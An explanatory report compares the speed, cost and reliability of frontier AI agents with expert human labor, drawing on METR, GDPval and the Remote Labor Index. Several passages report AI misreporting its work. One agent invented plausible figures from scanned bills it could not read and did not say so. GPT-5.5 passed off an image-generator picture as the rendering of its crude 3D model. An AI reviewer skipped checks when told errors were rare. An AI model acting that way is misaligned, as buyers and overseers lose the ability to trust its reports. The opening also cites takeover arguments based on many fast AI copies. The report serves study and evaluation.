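# Speed, cost and parallelism of frontier AI labor compared with expert human labor

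## Units for comparing model work with human work

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as Anthropic's Claude models and OpenAI's GPT models. Many companies now run them as agents, which work through a task in many steps using tools such as a browser or a code runner. An agent can write software, analyse data or draft a report, work that an employer would otherwise pay a professional to do. A comparison of the two kinds of labor has to cover how long each takes, what each costs, how many workers a buyer can put on the job and how often the output is good enough to use. Each of these can be measured in more than one unit, and the result depends heavily on the unit chosen.

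In one task used by METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, a programmer has to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the conversion rules from sample files. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) puts the task's length at 56 minutes for a skilled professional, which costs $140 at $150 an hour. Suppose, using invented figures, that each try takes an agent ten minutes and costs $4, and that half of its tries produce a working script. Each try is then between five and six times faster than the professional and 35 times cheaper. Per working script, the agent is 17.5 times cheaper, because the buyer pays for two tries on average. Ten copies running at once produce about thirty working scripts an hour, compared with the professional's one, though no single try finishes any sooner. A buyer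 who needs one particular script that the agent gets wrong every time gains nothing from its speed or low price.

The choice of unit matters beyond purchasing because arguments that AI could gain great power often rest on speed and the number of copies. Holden Karnofsky, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), argued that AI systems no smarter than people could overpower humanity if enough of them ran at once. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), pictured millions of copies of a model, each working ten to a hundred times as fast as a person. More recent warnings put the danger much closer. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who expects that systems improved by AI-driven research could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict", though the magazine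 adds that many premises of such arguments remain contested. To gain power, AI systems would still have to turn plentiful labor into money, influence, control of computers or military strength, and some ways of doing so reward many cheap attempts while others depend on getting a single result right.

### Time and quantity

An attempt is one try at a task by an agent, whether or not it succeeds. An accepted result is an output that a competent checker would use without redoing it. The success rate is the share of attempts that produce an accepted result.

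Wall-clock time is the elapsed time from the start of a task to its end. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes agents as typically several times faster than humans on tasks the agents complete. Agents type faster, but much of the gain comes from taking fewer actions, since an agent often writes in one go what a programmer builds piece by piece, and has less to look up. METR gives no exact times because these vary with the company hosting the model and with the agent's setup. The comparison also excludes time spent on failed attempts.

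Throughput is the total output per hour from all instances together, where an instance is one running copy of a model or agent. Extra instances raise throughput, but they shorten the wall-clock time of a single job only if the job splits into parts. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, which a thousand instances could finish in the time one instance takes to solve one problem. It contrasts this with debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who knows what has already failed can understand.

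Some accounts of large agent projects count labor in agent-workdays. An agent-workday is eight hours of agent running time, regardless of output. Ten instances that run for eight hours and fail at every task still count as ten agent-workdays. The unit therefore measures effort, and there is no fixed rate for converting it to human workdays.

### Four costs

A token is the unit of text a model reads and writes, about three quarters of an English word. The API price is what a developer charges outside customers per token, and it may differ from the developer's own running cost. The price per token is easy to look up but is a poor measure of what a task costs, because a model at half the price saves nothing if it uses twice as many tokens to finish the task.

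Cost per attempt counts all the tokens and everything else the agent consumes, so it can be much higher than the cost of the tokens alone. In July 2026 METR (2026) published trials of agents on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as little time as possible. The agents had continuous access to four servers of Nvidia H100 chips for testing their ideas, and those experiments made up around 70 to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR thinks its setup was wasteful, but even with a much leaner one, token prices alone would not predict the total cost.

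Cost per accepted result brings in failure. In a catalogue of capability measures, METR (2026) gives a formula from Erol and colleagues, who call the quantity cost-of-pass:

cost per correct answer = cost of one attempt ÷ probability that an attempt succeeds

For the script above, this is $4 ÷ 0.5, or $8. The formula leaves out review cost, the time or money spent deciding whether an output is acceptable, which can exceed the agent's own charge. It also assumes that retries are independent, which is often wrong. METR found that GPT-5, on tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, its average success rate would be 50%. A second attempt at every task would then raise the share solved to about 58%, rather than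 the 75% expected if retries were independent, and no number of retries would raise it above two thirds. *Expenditure on Agents* (Cunningham, 2026) describes the same pattern in terms of price: broadly, agents either do a task more cheaply than humans or cannot do it at all.

Cost per unit of final value is the amount spent divided by what the buyer gained. In the speedrun, the gain is shorter training time. Based on interviews with two prolific human contributors, METR estimated that each further 1% reduction takes about 16 hours of skilled work, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. Two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, seemed to make progress during their runs, but when METR retested their final programs, they were no faster than the starting point. The apparent gains came from random variation in training times, so the spending on those runs produced no value. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8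 made real gains, although METR judged only about 70% of the best models' contributions fit for the contest's maintainer to adopt.

From the same trials, METR derived the expenditure horizon, the largest budget at which an agent scores at least as high as a human who spends the same amount. Above that budget, the human achieves more for the same money. METR's estimates for the speedrun ranged from $0 to $3,000. The measure depends on the agent's returns leveling off sooner than the human's, and it has no finite value if the agent outscores the human at every budget.

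The value of a model's work need not rise in proportion to its success rate either. METR notes that going from 95% to 100% reliability can be worth far more than going from 40% to 45%, because at 100% the buyer can stop planning for failure.

### The human side of the comparison

The full employment cost of a worker includes the hourly wage, payroll taxes, insurance, paid leave, equipment, a share of managers' and recruiters' time, and paid hours not spent on tasks. At a wage of $75 an hour, a programmer earns $70 for the 56-minute script, but if the full cost is 50% higher than the wage, the employer pays $105. Comparing an agent's price with the wage alone therefore makes the agent look more expensive relative to the programmer than it is. Counting only the agent's tokens, and leaving out the time of the engineer who set it up, makes the agent look cheaper than it is. METR's $150 is a rough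 value for human time, and METR warns that the true cost could be significantly higher or lower.

Knowledge of the project changes the measured human time far more than overheads do. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software repairs to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained the code. At that ratio, a repair that takes a contractor an hour would take a maintainer between three and twelve minutes. An agent that needs ten minutes would be six times faster than the contractor but possibly slower than the maintainer. The agents' success rates on these repairs matched those predicted from the contractors' times and were lower than those predicted from the maintainers' times.

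Human professionals also fail at tasks, so a fair comparison divides the price of their work by their success rate, as it does for agents. METR's human testers had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended leading universities. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts (51%) on the two sets of longer tasks, and in 236 of 249 on one-step tasks lasting seconds. At a 51% success rate, the $140 script costs about $273 per accepted result if failed attempts take as long as successful ones. A strong employee who knows the project would presumably do better than hired testers facing an unfamiliar problem, so the correction varies between workplaces.

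### Time horizon

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, uses human time to express how difficult a task is. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in a fraction of that time.

To compute a horizon, METR first pays professionals to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. The tasks in the original study ranged in length from one second to 30 hours. Among them were picking out a program file by its name (three seconds), repairing the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes) and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster (eight hours). METR then has each agent try every task several times and fits a curve to the results:

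probability of success = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the time the task takes a human, σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the probability is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon on the same curve is h · e^(−1.39/β). In the 2025 study it was four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon, so a model that succeeded half the time on day-long tasks reached 80% success only on tasks of an hour or two.

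In September 2026, the newest entry on METR's chart was an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, added in May. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) gives METR's 50% estimate for it as at least 16 hours. According to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the chart shows about four hours at 80%.

With that entry, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR needs many tasks above and below the length at which an agent succeeds half the time, and few of its tasks are still hard enough for the agents to fail. In a February 2026 progress report, METR (2026) acknowledged that the tasks behind the original horizon had mostly taken human contractors eight hours or less. The uncertainty was already wide for Claude Opus 4.6, released that month. Its estimated horizon was 12 hours, and Lee (2026) reports a confidence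 interval from 5 to 66 hours in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

The human times are another source of error. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with failed human attempts included, and the horizons rose by 28 to 47%. The doubling rate changed by less than 10% in every version, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon value. Difficulty for the models also doesn't rise steadily with human time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between two and 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for the models, so a rise from three minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to five hours.

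METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer with little or no context could finish in two hours. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and each has clear instructions and automatic scoring. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, objects that such tasks are unrealistic and that the human sample is small and biased, and concludes that the measure provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. That conclusion is too strong when applied to the trend, but METR itself found that agents do worse on messier tasks of the same length. Its update of 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one of them, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none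 of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Naam compares the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own internal work. He calculates that models reach 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after his own adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. His projection of METR's trend to newer models gives horizons 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap probably comes from measuring human time differently. METR found that contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so if the companies count the time of staff who know the project, that difference would explain much of the gap. Messier work and error in the projection would then have to account for the remaining factor of roughly two to eight.

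## How errors, checking and task structure change the comparison

### Trying the agent first

A buyer who gives a task to an agent pays for the attempt and then for someone to decide whether the output is usable. If it isn't, a professional does the task by hand. Let a be the cost of one attempt, v the review cost, p the success rate and H the professional's price for the whole task. The buyer always pays a and v, and also pays H whenever the agent fails:

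expected cost = a + v + (1 − p) · H

The agent is worth trying if this comes to less than H, which means that

p > (a + v) ÷ H

*GDPval* (2025), OpenAI's comparison of models with professionals on office tasks, uses the same formula, which reduces GPT-5's speed advantage on those tasks from 90 times to 1.12 times.

A hypothetical task takes a professional seven hours at $60 an hour, or $420. An agent's attempt takes ten minutes and costs $4, and reviewing it takes 1.5 hours and costs $90. Counting only the attempt, the agent is 105 times cheaper. But if it succeeds 40% of the time and the professional redoes the failed tasks, the expected cost is $4 + $90 + 0.6 × $420 = $346, which is only about 1.2 times cheaper. Making the agent free would lower that by only $4. Expected time falls by a similar proportion, from 420 minutes to 352. The agent breaks even on cost at a success rate of about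 22%. If it never failed but the buyer still reviewed every output, each task would cost $94, about 4.5 times less than the professional charges.

The formula counts a failed output as worthless, which is often too pessimistic. If the professional can repair a failed draft in half the time a fresh start would take, the expected cost drops to $220. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) varies the repair cost from zero to the cost of a full redo, which in this example gives a saving between 1.2-fold and 4.5-fold. The formula also leaves out review of the professional's own work. If a supervisor's review costs the same $90, the break-even success rate falls from 22% to 18%.

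A more serious difficulty is that review may cost nearly as much as the work. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, argues that a reviewer must know or work out the correct analysis to find an error, so a proper check means doing the job again. If v equals H, no success rate makes the agent worthwhile. The argument applies better to a judgment about evidence than to a data-conversion script, which a buyer can test on sample files without knowing how to write it. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, observe that the first widely used AI products produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which a person can check in seconds.

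### Failures that the review misses

Reviewers also pass bad work. Let m be the share of failures that a reviewer misses, and L the later cost of each one:

expected cost = a + v + (1 − p) · [(1 − m) · H + m · L]

If the reviewer of the $420 task misses one failure in ten, the expected cost of trying the agent first is about $321 plus 6% of L, the cost of a missed failure. This is cheaper than hiring the professional only if a missed failure costs less than about $1,650. At $5,000 per missed failure, the buyer would spend $621 on average, about 50% more than the professional charges.

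Professionals also hand over work with hidden faults, so a fair comparison counts only the extra faults that come with using AI. Lijo defines the break-even defect cost as the time saved per task divided by the number of extra faults per task. If a tool saves 18 minutes a task but lets through three more faults per hundred tasks, it saves time overall only if each fault takes less than 600 minutes to fix. He applies the measure to an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, who gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. Using GPT-4 therefore saved time overall only if someone could catch and fix a wrong answer in under 47 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole task took without it.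 GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results are little evidence about current models, but the calculation works for any model.

An average value of L can hide a few very expensive cases. *GDPval*'s graders re-examined the GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's and rated about 29% as bad or worse, including about 3% as catastrophic, such as giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud.

A reviewer can lower m by looking for longer, and Lijo calculates how long is worthwhile. He assumes that the chance of having missed a fault falls exponentially with time spent looking. In his example, a fault takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while a missed fault wastes 600 minutes. A reviewer who knows the agent's error rate should then stop once the chance of a remaining fault falls to 0.85%. That threshold is the same whether the agent errs in 30% of drafts or 3%, so a better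 agent saves review time but doesn't reduce the number of faults that get through. A tenfold drop in the error rate saves only about 12 minutes.

If fewer than 0.85% of the agent's drafts contain errors, the buyer can stop reviewing them, which removes the 4.5-fold limit. To establish with 95% confidence that the error rate is this low, the buyer would have to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no errors.

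### Repeated attempts

Agents are cheap enough to run many times on the same task. If attempts succeed independently of one another, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Twenty attempts at a 10% success rate give an 88% chance of at least one good output, for at most $80 at $4 each. To benefit, the buyer needs a cheap and reliable way to find the good output, such as the software that checks formal mathematical proofs. If a person instead reviews the outputs at $90 each until one passes, the expected total cost for up to twenty attempts is about $825, nearly twice the professional's price. Without any check, the buyer has about two good outputs among the twenty but cannot tell which.

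Most automatic checks let some bad work through. Suppose a set of software tests passes every correct program and 5% of wrong ones. If an agent writes 1,000 programs and 10% are correct, 100 correct programs and 45 wrong ones pass, so 31% of the passing programs are wrong. Rerunning the agent until a program passes doesn't change that percentage.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, tested repeated attempts on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. They had models of the time write 200 programs for each exercise, accepted the first that passed the standard tests, and then checked it with a larger set of hidden tests. Even if computing was free, the best number of attempts was often below ten, because the exercises that need many attempts tend to be the hard ones, where a program that passes the standard tests is more likely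 to be wrong. When a wrong program did more harm than a correct one did good, the best number of attempts for a weak model could be zero.

Newer agents working on real software also produce work that passes tests but is unusable. METR (2026) asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge code changes written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of those that passed the automatic tests. The Decoder reports that the trial covered 296 contributions and four maintainers, and that the agents could not revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. Tests can also reject good work, since OpenAI found that some in popular coding benchmarks fit one solution so closely that they can fail other correct ones. A buyer who can run the agent again loses little from these wrongful rejections, provided the tests accept at least some correct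 solutions.

A buyer who can't check the answers might take the most common one among many attempts. This works if the wrong answers differ, but models often make the same mistake. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on the same questions. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly. The majority answer was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model got 90.5% right. On a typical question, 87% of the models that were wrong picked the same wrong option.

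Repeated attempts by a single model also share errors, as METR's results for GPT-5 showed. In the $420 example, a second attempt before calling in the professional lowers the expected cost from $346 to $302 if attempts are independent. If the agent instead always succeeds on 40% of tasks and always fails on the rest, the second attempt and its review add no successes and raise the expected cost to $402.

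### Chains of steps

If a task is a chain of n steps that must all succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. With 20 steps at 95% each, the task succeeds only 36% of the time. For the whole task to reach 95%, each step would need a success rate of 99.7%.

In real tasks, an agent can notice a mistake and go back, so mistakes do less damage than in a simple chain of steps. If the risk of failure were the same in every minute of work, the 80% time horizon would be about a third of the 50% horizon, but Kwa and colleagues at METR found that it was between a quarter and a sixth. As tasks get longer, success therefore declines more gradually than a constant risk would predict, probably because tasks of the same length vary widely in how hard they are for models.

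Checking after every step would catch errors early, but each check costs review time. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm that can instead let an agent run several steps and review only the last one. If one review takes time t and the agent repeats the whole run until the result passes, the expected review time for k steps is

t ÷ (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₖ)

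In one example, a person needs 25, 6 and 8 units of time for three steps, and the agent succeeds at them 95%, 30% and 90% of the time. If the firm decides about each step separately, the person does the first two and reviews the agent's work on the third, which takes 35.4 units in total. If the agent does all three and the person reviews the work only at the end, the total is 15.6 units, even though the agent usually fails on the middle step.

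The saving is this large only if reruns are free, failures are independent, and the final review catches earlier errors without taking longer. If the agent made the same mistake on the middle step every time, the firm would keep paying for reviews and never get a usable result.

### Work that has to wait

When only part of a job can be split, a formula that the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel computers in 1967 gives the limit on how much extra instances can speed it up. If s is the share of the original time that must stay in sequence and N is the number of instances, then

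speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

If 10% of a job has to be done in sequence, ten instances finish it 5.3 times as fast as one instance, and a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast. Adding more instances can never make it more than ten times as fast.

Lijo points out that human review sets the same kind of limit. In the $420 example, review takes 1.5 of the original seven hours, so even an agent that worked instantly and never failed could make the task at most 4.7 times faster. A single reviewer can check only about five outputs in an eight-hour day, however many instances run at once.

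### Totals, best attempts and weakest parts

More attempts help some kinds of work far more than others. In a 1983 paper on public goods, the economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three ways in which separate contributions combine. Sometimes the total counts. Sometimes only the best contribution does, as when several batteries fire at one incoming missile and a single hit is enough. Sometimes the weakest decides the result, as when each landowner on a low island builds a stretch of sea wall and the lowest stretch lets the water in. Applied to agents, his distinction gives:

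| Value depends on | Example | Effect of more attempts | Effect of an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The total | Cataloguing a million photographs | Output rises in proportion | Subtracts its own cost |
| The best attempt | Finding a faster algorithm | Chance of success rises, with less gained from each new attempt | Wastes one attempt, if a check catches it |
| The weakest part | Running a company's payroll | Little, unless someone checks each part | Can spoil the whole |

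When a task's value is the sum of its outputs, producing more helps only if the average output is worth more than it costs. Suppose a correct catalogue entry is worth 10 cents and a wrong one does 50 cents of damage. Even an agent that costs nothing to run must then get more than 83% of entries right to add value, and below that rate each additional entry increases the expected loss.

When only the best attempt counts, many poor attempts can beat a few good ones, but the gains from more attempts shrink quickly. If the quality of an agent's attempts follows a bell curve, the best of ten is on average 1.5 standard deviations above the agent's mean, the best of a hundred 2.5 and the best of a thousand 3.2. If a professional's ordinary work is four standard deviations above that mean, the agent would need about 22,000 attempts for an even chance of matching it once, and the buyer would still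 have to find the matching attempt.

A larger volume of work cannot make up for low quality when one weak part can ruin the whole product. The economist Michael Kremer built a theory of production on this idea in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In his model, the quality of each worker multiplies the value of everyone else's work, so several mediocre workers cannot replace one good one. A 20-step task succeeds 82% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, but only 36% of the time if each is 95% reliable. A firm also loses more from one unreliable step if the rest of its work is good. Lowering a single step from 99% to 95% reduces a firm's success rate more than twice as much when the other 19 steps are at 99% as when they are at 95%.

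A buyer can sometimes keep errors from compounding by adding a cheap, reliable check after each step. Suppose an agent has a 95% chance of getting each step of a 20-step job right. Without checks, nearly two thirds of its runs fail. With checks and independent retries, it finishes the job in about 21 step attempts on average.

Bulk work of mediocre quality has the advantage when the job divides into independent parts, checking takes little effort compared with doing the work, and failures do little harm. The first condition is the easiest to judge in advance, although parts that look independent often depend on a shared decision that someone has to make first.

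Herbold (2026), in *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?*, simulated teams of developers and agents in 432 scenarios and searched for the cheapest team in each. Bugs that reached users were the largest cost, and 61% of the agent budget went on finding bugs. Teams with highly capable agents usually cost less than all-human teams, while weak agents gave no consistent saving. The agents' capability mattered more than the price of their tokens. The simulation rests on assumed bug costs and has not yet been tested against real teams, but this ranking follows from the same arithmetic as the $420 example, where a few expensive failures outweigh the price of the attempts.

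Catalini and colleagues argue that firms using unchecked agents keep the savings while other people bear much of the risk of failure. Such a firm may profit from bulk work even when the total cost, including the harm to others, exceeds the gain.

### AI reviewers in place of human ones

Where no automatic test covers the work, cheap checking would have to come from AI reviewers. *The End of Code Review* (2026), a position paper, argues that agents can already do everything human code reviewers do, at lower cost, and that people are poor at spotting deep logical errors in AI-written code. It adds that human review cannot keep up with the volume of code agents produce.

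In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), the top five findings of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 covered 71.9% of known bugs at a cost of $2.97. The earlier Claude Opus 4.6 covered 47.7%. Combining AI and human findings raised the share to 82.1%, so people still caught bugs that the model missed. The AI reviewers did worse on large industrial codebases.

AI reviewers do much worse at judging whether something is missing or should be there at all. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) examined changes to the files that tell coding agents how to behave. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns about the changes, and three AI reviewers, given the same changes and the full codebase, reproduced between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns. A match required raising the same concern in the same direction, but this strict scoring is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The AI reviewers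 commented mostly on formatting, broken references and consistency with specifications. In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026), developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions that AI agents made, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions.

A reviewer that can find errors may not look for them if it believes they are rare. Lijo had Claude Sonnet 5.5 review AI-written briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings, and planted a wrong figure in 30% of them. When the model was told the true error rate, it let no wrong figure through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. Instructing it to treat the stated rate as unverified did not help. Whenever the model looked up a line that exposed the error, it corrected the figure. The experiment covers one model with the costs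 of checking written into its prompt, so the rates may not carry over to other setups.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than their number suggests, because they tend to be wrong about the same things. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to pick the better of two answers and converted the correlation between their errors, ρ, into an equivalent number of independent judges:

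n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) · ρ)

Ten judges built on small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93% of the time, but their correlation was 0.56, so they were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports a similar loss and finds that the best single judge beats the panel.

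A reviewer model from a different company may still share the errors of the model it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models shared more errors when they came from the same developer, and also when they were more accurate. In the newer tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier judges from different developers shared about as many errors as judges from the same developer.

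AI review can still be the cheapest choice when a missed failure does little damage. Suppose an AI reviewer of the $420 task costs $3 and misses 28% of failures, while a human reviewer costs $90 and misses 10%. If neither rejects good work and the professional makes no errors, AI review has the lowest expected cost when a missed failure costs less than about $1,230. Human review is cheapest between $1,230 and $1,650, and above $1,650 it is cheapest to give the task to the professional from the start. If the AI reviewer tends to miss the same errors as the agent, and so misses half of the failures, AI review is cheapest only when a missed failure costs less than about $780.

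## Tests that price the same task for models and professionals

The $420 task is hypothetical, but its figures are close to real ones. In OpenAI's *GDPval*, the average task takes a professional 404 minutes and costs $361, and an expert needs another 109 minutes, worth $86, to check a model's version. In several other studies since 2025, people and models did the same work, or experienced workers judged what models produced. Their results differ widely. In February 2026, the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of one set of tasks, but the best score on another set was 4%.

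### What "100 times faster and cheaper" leaves out

OpenAI drew its tasks from the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US economic output. Within them, it picked 44 occupations that involve mostly computer work and have the highest total pay. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. Each task includes a request, usually some reference files, and a professional's finished work. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment maker prepares a client's quote from a price list, in line with World Health Organization standards. OpenAI released 220 of the tasks and used those to compare speed and cost.

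The human price of each task is the time it takes multiplied by the median wage in that occupation, which works out at about $54 an hour. Professionals estimated the times themselves, and others in the same field checked them. OpenAI concedes that people with this much experience would cost more than the median. Task values also vary widely around the average, with half of the tasks worth $175 or less and the most expensive worth $4,114.

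Other experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled versions from the model and the professional, although xAI's Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Graders agreed with one another only 71% of the time, partly because they judged style and layout as well as accuracy.

The widely repeated claim that models do this kind of work about 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than professionals comes from dividing the human time and cost by the model's running time and API price. For GPT-5, the ratios were 90 for speed and 474 for cost, so an average attempt took about four and a half minutes and cost 76 cents. The calculation leaves out review and counts every output as finished work, although graders preferred GPT-5's version only 39% of the time.

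OpenAI's appendix adds the missing costs under two scenarios. The first is the single reviewed attempt from the previous section. In the second, the professional keeps requesting and reviewing new attempts until one passes. In each pair of numbers below, the first compares speed with that of a professional working alone, and the second compares cost. A number below 1 means using the model takes longer or costs more.

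| Model | How often graders preferred its work | Attempt only | One attempt, with review | Repeated attempts, with review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327 / 5,172 | 0.87 / 0.90 | 0.46 / 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186 / 1,265 | 1.02 / 1.06 | 1.06 / 1.22 |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161 / 480 | 1.08 / 1.13 | 1.28 / 1.47 |
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90 / 474 | 1.12 / 1.18 | 1.39 / 1.63 |

GPT-4o, the oldest of the four, had by far the largest speed and cost advantage per attempt, but using it made the work slower and more expensive. The newer models took longer and cost more per attempt, but they succeeded often enough to save a little time and money. The last column assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. METR's results for GPT-5 cast doubt on that assumption, so the column may overstate the savings. OpenAI sees a bias toward understating them, because a professional who reviews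 several attempts learns to write better instructions and check faster.

OpenAI's measured review time is probably longer than a buyer would need to accept or reject one output, because the graders it timed were comparing at least two. If review took half as long, a single GPT-5 attempt would make the work about 1.3 times faster and 1.4 times cheaper. At the measured review time, even a model that won every comparison would be only 3.6 times faster and 4.2 times cheaper than the professional.

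OpenAI had no cost figures for other companies' models, so its table leaves out the best performer in the original test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, which matched or beat the professional on 47.6% of tasks. By February 2026 the top score had risen to 74%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for the research group Epoch AI. Graders preferred the model's work on 60% of tasks and called a tie on 14%. If its attempts took as long and cost as much as GPT-5's, and the buyer accepted ties, trying GPT-5.2 Pro first would make the work about 1.8 times faster and halve the cost.

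Later models have probably passed 74%. Brand and Burnham already thought Claude Opus 4.6 might, because it beat a slightly weaker version of GPT-5.2 when the company Artificial Analysis ran the public tasks. Artificial Analysis used an AI judge to compare models only with each other, so its results don't include a success rate against people.

### Failures that look like finished work

OpenAI's human times were estimates. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) instead recorded the computer activity of people and agents as they worked. They hired three freelancers for each of 16 tasks through Upwork, an online marketplace, and gave the same tasks to four agents. The tasks included checking attendance records, modelling stock prices and designing a company's web page. Programs scored the results at several checkpoints.

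On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time than the freelancers, making them about 8.5 times faster. The freelancers charged $24.79 per task on average. OpenHands, an open-source agent, cost $0.94 per task with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4, or 26 and 10 times less per attempt. The agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the freelancers'. If that doubled OpenHands' cost per successful task relative to the freelancers', it would still be 5 to 13 times cheaper, not counting the cost of reviewing its work.

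Review would be harder than usual, because some failures looked like finished work. An agent that had to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet could not read the images, so it filled in plausible numbers and didn't mention the problem. Another struggled to extract figures from the user's company reports and searched the web for other copies. A reviewer who skimmed the spreadsheet would accept the invented figures. Finding the error means reading the bills, which is most of the original task.

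The freelancers also did work that a passing grade doesn't reflect. Two of the three who designed a web page made theirs work on phones and tablets, while every agent's page was suited only to laptops.

About a quarter of the freelancers' work involved AI tools, so the human figures include some help from models. People who used AI for a single step worked 24.3% faster than those without it, while those who gave it the whole task worked 17.7% slower, partly because they had to check and debug the results. Going by the study's percentages, the slower group was only about three people, and Wang and colleagues suspect they were also less skilled at the work.

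### Paid freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 paid projects that freelancers had already completed. Many involve 3D models, architectural drawings, video or music. According to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the projects took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60 on average, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would consider the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

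When the test came out in October 2025, the best agent passed six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Newer models now lead the Scale Labs leaderboard. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, is first with 21.25%, one project ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 20.83%.

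Some of the improvement comes from better test conditions. The first agents had an hour per project and little of the software they needed. Agents now get up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent that criticises their drafts. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% under these newer conditions. Fable 5 nearly doubled that score with the same kind of setup but three times the budget.

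The Center for AI Safety limits spending to $50 on each of these projects, or $150 for Fable 5. By the break-even rule from the previous section, an agent that spends $150 on a $632.60 project must succeed about 24% of the time to be worth trying, even if review is free. Fable 5 scored well below that. For Opus 4.8, at $50, the break-even rate is 7.9%, just below its actual score. Most attempts end before they reach the limit, so the true thresholds are lower, but paying someone to review the work would raise them.

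An AI judge would make that review cheaper, but the one the Center built was far too lenient on newer models. It opened the files in real applications, and the Center had adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. Yet it passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. It made a crude 3D model and used an image generator for the attractive picture. To catch this, a judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the shapes, and agents are still poor at operating 3D software.

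### Why the scores are so far apart

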